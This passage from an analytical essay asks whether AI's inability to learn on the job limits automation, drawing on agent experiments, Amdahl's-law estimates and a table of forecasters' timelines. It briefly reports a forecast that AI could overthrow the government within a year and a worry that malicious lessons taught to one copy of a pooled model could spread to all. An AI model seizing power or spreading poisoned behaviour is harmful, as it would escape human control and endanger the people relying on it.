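| Agent that keeps its experience | Agent restored every night | New employee | Likely interpretation |
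|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 85% | There is a lot to learn, and the agent does not learn it |
| 60% → 80% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 85% | The agent learns nearly as much as a person |
| 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 62% | The job offers little to learn |
| 25% → 25% | 25% → 25% | 60% → 85% | The agent does not learn, but something else is already wrong in the first month |

Only the first pattern would support Patel's account with little qualification. In the last pattern, the agent starts 35 points behind a person who is also new to the firm, so weaknesses other than a lack of continual learning account for more than half of the final 60-point gap.

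Under the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need about 390 pieces of work in each group to detect a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%, and more if results varied widely between firms.

### Why totals for the whole economy can't identify the cause

Surveys and market data show that AI is already widely used and is affecting demand for work. The analytics firm DX surveyed 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies and found that 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month. A company's programmers can all use AI regularly and all keep their jobs, so this figure doesn't show what prevents replacement.

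Freelancing should be among the first kinds of work affected by AI that can't learn on the job, because clients often hire a stranger for a single project. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to LLMs. Freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one.

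This would follow from Patel's argument, but also from slow adoption. A client who uses ChatGPT instead of a freelancer doesn't need a legal department's approval or have to dismiss anyone. The market is not simply shrinking, either. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

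National employment figures are even harder to interpret. Ignoring any new work that AI creates, the share of jobs it replaces is roughly

share replaced = share of jobs AI can do × share of those jobs where employers have acted on it

A fall in employment doesn't show whether replacement is limited by what AI can do or by how few employers have adopted it. A 5% fall could mean that AI can do only 5% of jobs and every employer is making full use of it, or that it can do 50% of jobs and only a tenth of employers have replaced workers with it. Further replacement would require better AI in the first case, perhaps AI that learns on the job, but only more time in the second. The payroll study of young workers has the same limitation.

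Layoff announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on work, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to attribute the layoffs to AI. Productivity figures are also weak evidence, because AI's effect on them can be small and hard to isolate. If AI saves a fifth of the time on tasks that take up a tenth of working hours, output per hour rises by about 2%, which new machinery or a business upswing could also cause.

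Records from individual firms would be more useful if they showed how long each firm had used AI and for what work. If accounting practices that adopted agents in 2025 were still cutting bookkeeping jobs in 2028, even without upgrading their models, that would support Amodei's account of slow change inside companies. Patel's explanation would look much stronger if the cuts had stopped within a year while the agents kept making the same mistakes about the same clients.

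## Whether the same limit would stop AI from automating AI research

AI researchers learn a great deal on the job. If models can't replace bookkeepers and video editors because they don't learn this way, the same weakness might keep them from replacing AI researchers. This matters for every other occupation, because automated researchers could work on enabling models to learn on the job.

### Why AI research might be an exception

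Nearly everything an AI researcher produces is code or text, so a model has the advantage Amodei described with codebases. A laboratory can also keep a much fuller record than Patel could for his editors, because the software that runs experiments can save the settings, code and result of every run, including failed ones.

Many results in AI research come with a score, such as the loss on held-out text, so developers can use RL to train a model for this work.

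A laboratory also owns the logs, code and weights it would need to train a model on its own work. It can retrain as often as it likes without a client's permission, and its preferences aren't averaged with those of thousands of other customers, as happens to Cursor's users. A laboratory with thousands of agents would also avoid the 100-fold penalty that Patel estimated for running a private copy alone, because it can keep its own copy in use.

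The know-how is worth far more, too. A $30,000 classifier would have saved the biologist with the macrophages only $10,000. But suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computing power, and teaching a model about its past experiments makes its research 1% more efficient. That would save $100 million a year, so even a $30 million training run would pay for itself within four months, even if the laboratory were the only customer.

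None of this requires a model that learns the way people do. But a laboratory that retrains its models every month on its own experiments has a system that learns on the job, even though engineers choose the data and run the training. Kokotajlo called this kind of system janky. Part of the case for treating AI research as an exception is therefore that laboratories can afford a clumsy form of continual learning that a small business can't.

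### What researchers learn over years

The opposing case begins with taste, which is what researchers call the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If one researcher's ideas work one time in five and another's work one time in twenty, the first gets four times as many useful results from the same chips.

Research taste takes years to develop, partly because the most important results come slowly. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and the only sure test is a large training run. If each run takes three months, a researcher who follows them in sequence will see 40 in a decade. A person can learn from 40 examples, but RL usually needs far more attempts, and no laboratory can afford thousands of its largest runs. It could instead train a model on thousands of small runs and hope that the model's judgement carries over to large ones. This relies on generalisation,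 as Amodei's bet does, and one mistake can waste months of computing time.

Researchers also remember what failed, and why. Suppose a team tries a new way of adjusting weights in March, finds that it saves 5% of the computing power needed to train small models, and gives up in May when a large run becomes unstable. The logs would contain both results but might not record that two engineers blamed a faulty chip and thought the idea deserved another try. An agent that read the logs would probably rule the idea out, and one that never found them might spend two months repeating the work.

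Somebody also has to choose the goals. In the debate about recursive self-improvement that Patel hosted in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill distinguished between optimising a set goal and open-ended science. Lowering a model's loss on a fixed collection of text by 2% is a set goal, and every attempt gets a score. It is an open-ended question whether that loss is still the right thing to lower when customers want agents that can work unsupervised for a week. A good answer changes what counts as an improvement, and it may take a year to find out whether the answer was good.

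In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suspects that industry researchers expect AI to outdo them because they see how fast it is improving at engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large GPU clusters within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different, and that good ideas will become much more valuable than good execution. If so, automation would raise the value of the experience that models lack.

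### Research as a way round the limit

Kokotajlo argued in his reply to the 2025 essay that automated coding would speed up AI research, and that faster research would lead to continual learning. This could work even if researchers' experience is irreplaceable, because experienced people would still direct the research while agents wrote the code. If continual learning needed six more years of research at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut that to three. The argument is weaker if continual learning requires an idea that nobody has had, since faster coding helps people test ideas more than it helps them think of new ones.

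Greenblatt went further, claiming that AI could fully automate research before it learned from examples as efficiently as people do. A model that needed a thousand times as many examples as a person could still learn much of the work if the lab could supply them, as it can when experiments on tiny models finish in minutes. The model could not learn skills this way if researchers pick them up from a few enormous training runs, so Greenblatt's claim depends on how well experience with small experiments carries over to large ones.

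At the end of 2025, Patel did not believe that automated AI researchers would solve continual learning, because they would lack a child's ability to learn. But researchers can build something with an ability they lack, as people who couldn't fly did when they built aeroplanes. A stronger version of Patel's doubt is that solving continual learning may take years of accumulated experience, which the models can't acquire.

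In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Patel that systems trained wholly in a data centre could become extremely powerful without ever spending six months learning an office job. He saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI would be able to overthrow the government within a year, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

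An AI's lack of experience outside the data centre is a weak objection to automating AI research, because much of that work is done inside one. The objection does apply to the next step, in which the automated researcher has to build a system that can do everyone else's job. A data centre contains only the problems somebody has put there, so an AI that has never dealt with an angry client may have no way to get good at it, and real clients take time to respond.

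Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's distinction between a "superhuman AI researcher," which can take over only AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI," which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to build the second quickly. To do so, the AI researcher would need to understand which ability is missing and have some way to measure it, but it would not need that ability itself.

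### Five agents with and without their experience

A direct test is to give an agent a series of research problems, with and without its experience of the earlier ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* ran this test in November 2026 with five agents and nine families of tasks, including forecasting traffic, finding the formula behind noisy measurements, and making predictions from tables of data. Each family had three to five tasks, and the agents usually had 30 minutes per task. In stateful runs, the agent continued the same session with its conversation, files and code. In stateless runs, it started every task with a new session and an empty workspace. The weights stayed fixed in both kinds of run.

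In one family of tasks, the agent must learn to classify the rows of a table with 150 columns. In each task, the correct class depends on three columns, which change from task to task but always come from the same eight. An agent that notices this can largely ignore the other 142 columns in later tasks. The agents knew that the tasks shared the same data, but they had to discover what else carried over.

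The researchers measured efficiency by averaging the quality of the agent's best solution so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, over the whole time allowed. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that finds an 80-point solution after 6 minutes and never improves on it scores 80 × 24/30 = 64. If it needs 12 minutes to find the same solution, it scores 80 × 18/30 = 48, even though its final solution is just as good.

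| Agent | Final score without experience | Change in final score with experience | Change in efficiency with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |

A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the solutions found by the agents with experience were 24.0 points better on average. By the deadline, their lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

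The agents with experience led early mainly because they produced a working solution sooner, by 9.2 minutes for Kimi K3 and 8.6 minutes for Sonnet 4.6. But when the researchers measured only each agent's improvement on its own first solution, timed from that solution, every agent did worse with experience than without it. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agents with experience, since a better first solution leaves less room for improvement.

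Relevant notes did not reliably help either. In another experiment, four of the agents began each task in a new session and could carry over only cards summarising an agent's earlier findings. Compared with cards from an unrelated series, relevant cards improved the first solution for three agents but made the same three less efficient over the whole task. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant cards raised the final score by similar amounts compared with no cards. One very specific card kept Sonnet working on a weaker kind of model.

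So on problems like these, a capable agent without experience does about as well as an experienced one if it has the full half hour. This supports the case for an exception. Experience didn't improve the final scores of the two strongest agents, which is what we'd expect if general skill can replace experience, which premise 3 denies. But the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain they reported for either that agent or GPT-5.4. Only the efficiency gains of Sonnet and Kimi are clearly larger than this variation.

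Forgetting also matters less in half-hour tasks. An agent that doesn't know an idea has failed before can retry it and move on within minutes. At a large laboratory, repeating a failed experiment may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so remembering the failure is much more useful. On the other hand, some of the benefit may be a fixed head start, like the extra hour or so that METR's contractors needed. A head start of nine minutes would be 30% of a half-hour task but only 0.1% of a week. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15-, 30- and 60-minute versions of one task family, the benefit to its final score shrank as the tasks got longer. Nobody knows whether the benefit would keep shrinking in tasks that last weeks or start to grow once mistakes took more time and money to repeat.

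The experience was also unusually easy to retain. Most series lasted two and a half hours or less, and the one with 60-minute tasks took five hours, so the agents never had to preserve lessons from months of experiments through repeated summaries. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* suggests trying series of hundreds of tasks, or longer tasks such as post-training an LLM, which take around ten hours. These would still give the agent a score to raise, so they would not test whether it gets better at choosing what to study after a year of work at a laboratory.

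### Completion rates and a test of taste

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents used by the company's researchers complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

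Much of the code that runs models has automatic tests, so we might have expected agents to do better at it. They may lack knowledge of OpenAI's in-house systems, or the work may be harder. We can't tell which from the rates alone.

The rates also don't measure learning over months. OpenAI's models improved between March and October, so the rates could have risen just as much even if agents forgot everything each night. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. To measure learning, OpenAI would have to test October's model on the same tasks with and without what agents had learned at the company since March.

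Several hours is also short for a research project. If a project consisted of five consecutive two-to-four-hour tasks, and success at each was independent, an agent would finish it unaided only 2% of the time. In practice, a researcher would step in after a failure, so agents can save a lot of work without being able to run a project on their own.

People still do most of the planning at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how the company sorted agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Between January and August 2026, researchers increasingly used agents across the stages of research, but rarely for high-level planning. We would expect this if planning depends on experience, though researchers might also keep doing the planning themselves because they enjoy it.

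Models did worse than experienced researchers in a test of research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' preferences with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

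The test scored models against researchers' opinions of the proposals rather than how the research turned out, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks. The test also doesn't show whether a model's taste improves with experience. To find out, researchers could ask a model to judge proposals with and without a laboratory's records of earlier projects, then compare both sets of choices with how the research turned out.

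### How much a human share would slow research down

Agents are already speeding up research despite their limits in learning. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's overall progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

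Amdahl's law shows how far this could go if people still had to do part of the work. Let h be the share of research time, before automation, spent on work that will still need an experienced person. Let k be how many times faster AI makes everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As k becomes very large, the speed-up approaches 1/h, so no amount of speed in the automated part can take it beyond that.

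| Share that still needs human experience | Speed-up if AI makes the rest 10 times faster | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

A doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic is therefore possible even if nearly half of research still needs experienced people. It would also be enough for Kokotajlo's argument, which only requires people to reach continual learning sooner. But Patel now expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so research would have to go about six times faster. The share that needs experienced people would then have to be below 17% even if AI did everything else instantly, and about 7% if AI made everything else ten times faster.

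Learning on the job would therefore matter more to a laboratory as its agents got faster. Suppose humans still had to do 20% of the work and agents did the rest ten times as fast as humans. Making the agents infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 5 times. If the agents instead stayed at the same speed but gained enough of the researchers' experience to cut the human share to 5%, the speed-up would rise from 3.6 times to 6.9 times.

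The formula treats h as fixed, but it could rise or fall. Agents that watch researchers choose experiments may learn to make some of the choices, or a laboratory may hire more people to make them. But if agents run ten times as many experiments, people may have ten times as many results to interpret. Some experiments also take weeks however fast anyone writes the code, which limits the speed-up even if agents have all the experience they need.

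### What Patel changed and what he kept

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay, he described changing his mind over three months as he debated the question with others and watched AI improve in fields where people can check the answers.

Progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. The solution also weakens Patel's own argument from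 December, because people's failure to solve a problem for decades no longer shows that AI will fail too.

Patel thinks persistent trial and error, combined with a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about an obscure conjecture mainly because proving it might lead to new ideas, whereas an AI laboratory wants training methods that produce better models and doesn't much mind if nobody can explain why they work.

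Sholto Douglas argues in an unfinished post, which Patel summarises, that somebody could have invented the transformer two years before the 2017 paper that introduced it. Before that paper, many researchers already knew that attention could carry information across long sequences and let chips do more work in parallel. If good combinations of known ideas can go unused for years like this, a tireless AI agent might find them without an experienced researcher's memory of what has worked.

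It is much easier to see which ideas to combine once somebody has combined them. Suppose there are 200 known techniques and it costs $10,000 to test a combination. Testing all 19,900 pairs would cost $199 million, which a large laboratory could afford. Testing all 1.3 million sets of three would cost $13 billion. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for discoveries that lie close to known ideas. To make more distant discoveries, an agent needs enough taste to rule out nearly all combinations without testing them.

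Patel changed his estimate of how much an AI can achieve in research without learning on the job, but he still thought models need such learning to do most people's work. When a reader who used AI every day objected that they weren't seeing what the essay described, Patel replied that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and that current models are still worse than people at almost everything.

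He calls both GPT-3 and GPT-6 narrow but says GPT-6 does basically everything far better. He expects another advance of that size to produce systems as generally capable as people. But he also says the last advance left models unable to learn his video editor's job. Another six years' worth of similar progress, even if made in one year, might leave the same gap. The automated researchers would have to make progress on learning itself to close it.

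To do that, they would need a way to measure it. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague concepts into measures that a model can't game. Patel proposed several measures that don't depend on any particular kind of AI, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen and how soon a system trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

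The video game is the closest of these to learning on the job. A laboratory could run thousands of unfamiliar games at once and reward training methods that produced faster learners, without involving human clients. But a game has a score that measures performance, while an editor has to guess from a few remarks what the owner disliked. Patel expects improvements in learning methods to carry over to other tasks, because earlier ones did. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and both proved useful for many other tasks.

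Wu also argued that better data and practice environments account for much of AI progress. Patel accepts this. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. The public datasets had improved mainly because researchers filtered text better and generated better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do so too.

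This is good evidence that AI could automate work on pre-training data. It is weaker evidence that AI could do the same for the data needed to learn a particular job, because filtering helps only if the useful text already exists, and most of the reasons for Patel's editing decisions were never written down. Synthetic data might still help if it taught models to ask good questions and learn from a few corrections. The owner would then need to supply only the answers and corrections.

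## What the argument implies for when and how fast AI transforms the economy

Patel argued in June 2025 that models could not replace most workers until they learned on the job. He still thought so in November 2026, but by then he expected superintelligence by 2030, years earlier than he had before. These views are consistent because the date depends on whether AI can take over AI research before it can learn on the job, which his argument leaves open.

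### How one limit can give two dates

Suppose that continual learning good enough for office work would arrive in 2032 if people kept doing the research at today's pace. If AI could take over AI research in 2028 without continual learning, and worked four times as fast as people, it would finish the remaining four years of research in one, and continual learning would arrive in 2029. But if AI research itself requires continual learning, the research would not speed up in 2028, and the date would remain 2032.

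Let C be the year in which continual learning would arrive at the ordinary pace, R the year in which AI takes over research without it, and s how many times faster research then goes. If research doesn't need continual learning,

arrival = R + (C − R)/s

If automated AI research can go ahead without continual learning, the difficulty of continual learning has surprisingly little effect on when it arrives. If C, its arrival year at the ordinary pace of research, were 2044, the 16 years of research remaining in 2028 would take four years, and continual learning would arrive in 2032. Someone who thinks it is 18 years away at the ordinary pace, but that automated research can go ahead without it, should therefore expect it in the same year as someone who thinks it is six years away and that automated research has to wait for it.

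Kokotajlo made a similar point in his June 2025 reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He expected research to speed up so much around 2028 that an advance that seemed to belong in 2032 would come later in 2028.

The two branches also explain why forecasts can jump. Someone might be sure of the dates in the first example but unsure whether research needs continual learning. Their even-odds date is 2032 if they put the chance that it doesn't at 45%, and 2029 if they put it at 55%. A small change in their view of AI research therefore moves the forecast by three years, even if they learn nothing new about continual learning.

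Patel's revision looks much like this. In November, Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He based this on progress in mathematics and signs that AI was already speeding up research, not on any sign that models had begun to learn his editors' jobs. The bottleneck can therefore hold back automation in every occupation except AI research and still not last long.

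### How much faster automated research would go

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly doubts the speed-up. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance to a "software-only singularity" within three years. In that scenario, AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and each improvement helps them find the next. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away" as research accelerated. If the feedback stops early, as Erdil thinks likely, s stays close to 1, and continual learning arrives about when it would have anyway.

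Greenblatt's estimate is much higher. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, from August 2026, he expected four or five years of AI progress in a single year once AI matched the best human AI researchers. Computing power could not grow by five years' worth in that year, so better methods would have to make up the difference. He thought five years of progress would take about eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

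His own evidence suggests a slightly worse rate. He estimated that a model trained today with only as much computing power as GPT-3, released in 2020, would match the best model from about three years ago. If so, six years of better methods were worth about three years of overall progress. At that rate, five years of overall progress would take ten years' worth of better methods.

Patel doubted that automated researchers could do this without human experts, since labs had spent tens of billions of dollars on practice material that experts helped create. Greenblatt replied that labs spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that much of the improvement came from knowing which practice environments to build. Patel pointed out that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that a small share of spending doesn't make something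 dispensable. Greenblatt suggested a better test: train one model with today's methods and hardly any experts, train another with 2024's methods and many experts, and compare them. He expected the first to do quite well.

They also disagreed about whether the resulting AI could do everyone else's job. Greenblatt imagined training it in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from feedback. It could then start at the chipmaker TSMC knowing little about the company and learn the work through something like scaled-up in-context learning. He thought models could already learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel answered that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a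 quick learner would do well with some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow.

### Dated forecasts and what they are about

Forecasters often give dates for different events. Greenblatt gave even odds that AI would do all AI research by 2030 or 2031 and that it would beat people at any job by about 2033. Yet if he saw AI take over AI research, he would expect it to beat people at any job within about a year.

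These estimates are consistent. For example, a forecaster might consider five futures equally likely, with AI taking over research in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2032 and 2035. If AI masters every job five years later in the 2031 and 2035 futures and one year later in the other three, it does so in 2029, 2030, 2036, 2033 and 2040 respectively. The median dates are then 2031 for research and 2033 for every job, which are two years apart, although the median delay is only one year. Subtracting one median date from the other can therefore overstate the median delay.

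The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, forecasts several milestones separately. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), gives a date for an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano was talking about AI that is much better than people at almost everything.

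| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any office job as well and as quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same kind of learning | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| A sceptic | November 2025 | AGI, including the ability to learn quickly | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years after an early version in 2026 |
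| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | During 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI video editor as good as a person with six months in the job | One to three years, a 50/50 hunch |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI does all AI research | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI beats people at any job | Around 2033 |
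| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

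The forecasts by Christiano and by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

Patel's position in 2025 implies that automating AI research has to wait for better learning. So does the position of the sceptic, who argued that research keeps changing and a system that needs enormous amounts of data can't keep up. The positions of Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Christiano and, in late 2026, Patel imply that it doesn't have to wait.

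The most recent forecasts depend heavily on one study. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 times for METR's range, and a forecaster who started from 1.2 would have much less reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

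Kokotajlo's dates have also moved both later and earlier. When he wrote *AI 2027*, he gave even odds of an intelligence explosion by 2027, and by June 2025 he had moved that date to 2028. In the first months of 2026, he moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, less than three months before the large change in November.

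Employers would need more time after any of these milestones to replace most workers. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten also separates what AI can do from how widely it is used. It gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but its central scenario allows up to ten years after that for AI to be doing half of them. If continual learning arrived in 2029 and adoption took two to ten years, large-scale replacement would come between 2031 and 2039.

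### Forecasts that are already due

Douglas's prediction for 2026 has a few weeks left, but it has failed by Patel's standard, because in late November Patel still couldn't use GPT-6 as his video editor. A defender could cite Cursor's Composer, and the word "satisfying" has no agreed test. But Composer better fits Douglas's more cautious prediction, from May 2025, that learning on the job would start to appear within a year or two.

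Patel's prediction in December 2025 has been a little more accurate. Patel thought the laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that would count as progress. Mind Lab described its September model as continual learning, and Composer's updates are real progress, but neither comes from one of the largest laboratories.

The prediction Patel attributed to Douglas and Bricken, that AI would do a person's taxes by the end of 2026, is also nearly due. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a computer-use test, which is hard to call reliable. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* offers a reason for the slow progress. A thousand copies of a model can practise in identical copies of a codebase, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page,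 so developers have to build imitation websites first.

Forecasts of research progress have erred in the other direction, by underestimating it. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The project itself read METR's report as showing that this had happened. The sceptic of November 2025 had argued that no LLM had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, and within a year an LLM had solved a Millennium Prize problem. That removes one of the reasons for a forecast of 2032, though it doesn't refute the forecast.

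So forecasters have tended to predict progress in learning and computer use too early, and progress in research too late. We would expect this pattern if research doesn't need continual learning. But the pattern rests on only a handful of forecasts, and a speed-up in research that people still direct doesn't show that AI could do research without them.

### Pooling what many copies learn

Once it arrives, continual learning could also speed up economic change. In 2025, Patel suggested that copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs. He called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Unlike an intelligence explosion driven by AI research, it would not require models to write better successors.

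By mid-2026, Patel had described in more detail how this might work at the end of 2027. A copy of the model would work alongside someone for a week, and that person would then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the rating was positive, the developer would train what the copy had learned into the base model, perhaps by self-distillation, and every other user would benefit. Patel estimated that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for customers, and he thought it wasteful that this hardly improves the models.

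The nearest existing example, Cursor's autocomplete model, is far less ambitious. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits people accept. Patel noted that nobody had yet shipped a model that learned different things for different users, because a person can learn from a single session but one session has too little data to train a better model. Pooling data across users makes up for this only where many of them have the same problem.

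By December 2025, Patel had become more cautious about how abrupt the change would be. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers have been improving ever since. He expected one laboratory to make a start, others to work out how and copy it, and human-level learning to come years later. He described Beren Millidge's idea that specialised agents could do different jobs and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. He also expected each additional copy to contribute less, perhaps following a power law.

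The returns from extra copies depend on how much of the work consists of rare problems. Suppose each copy does one job, and a certain problem comes up in one job in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the first 1,000 copies has met it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000 copies the chance is over 99%, so the millionth copy has almost nothing to add. If the problem comes up in one job in a million, however, the chance is only 0.1% with 1,000 copies and 63% with a million. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, who like Patel gave no data, accepted Patel's view for consulting but thought that in AI research even the billionth copy would see important things the others had missed.

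Pooling may also not produce superintelligence in the usual sense. A system as good as an experienced worker in every occupation would know far more than any person, and it might make discoveries by combining fields. But pooling the lessons of a thousand competent video editors doesn't by itself produce an editor better than the best human.

In August 2026, Patel predicted that the advantage of having the best model would grow once deployment became part of training, because that model would attract the most users and learn the most from them. Laboratories would then have to release models sooner, according to *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Anthropic reportedly used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it. If a rival's weaker model spent those months learning from customers, it might overtake Mythos.

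This is in some tension with his view in December, when he expected that the first laboratory to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage. He noted that similar advantages in the past, such as having more chatbot users to learn from, had done little to reduce competition. The two views are consistent if rivals can copy the method but not the experience. The size of the resulting lead again depends on diminishing returns. If 5,000 copies learn nearly everything useful, a laboratory with a million copies has little advantage over one with 10,000.

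Patel also expected AI minds to become more varied as copies had different experiences. He saw a new danger in pooling what the copies learned, because a customer might deliberately teach one something malicious that would then spread to everyone.

### What a lifetime of learning would cost

Patel wrote in 2025 that pooled learning could produce superintelligence "quite rapidly". Whether it could depends on how much computation humanlike learning needs. Greenblatt's figure of about 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime is consistent with a brain performing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At the same rate, six months in a job, or about 1,000 working hours (3.6 million seconds), comes to 1.1 × 10²¹ operations.

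A training run of 10²⁷ operations would then be enough for more than 900,000 six-month periods of work experience. On a chip that did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour, learning one job would take 750 hours and cost $2,250. That is much less than the $15,000 in output that Patel might lose while a new video editor learns the job. If models could learn this cheaply, Patel's fast outcome would be quite plausible, even without better algorithms.

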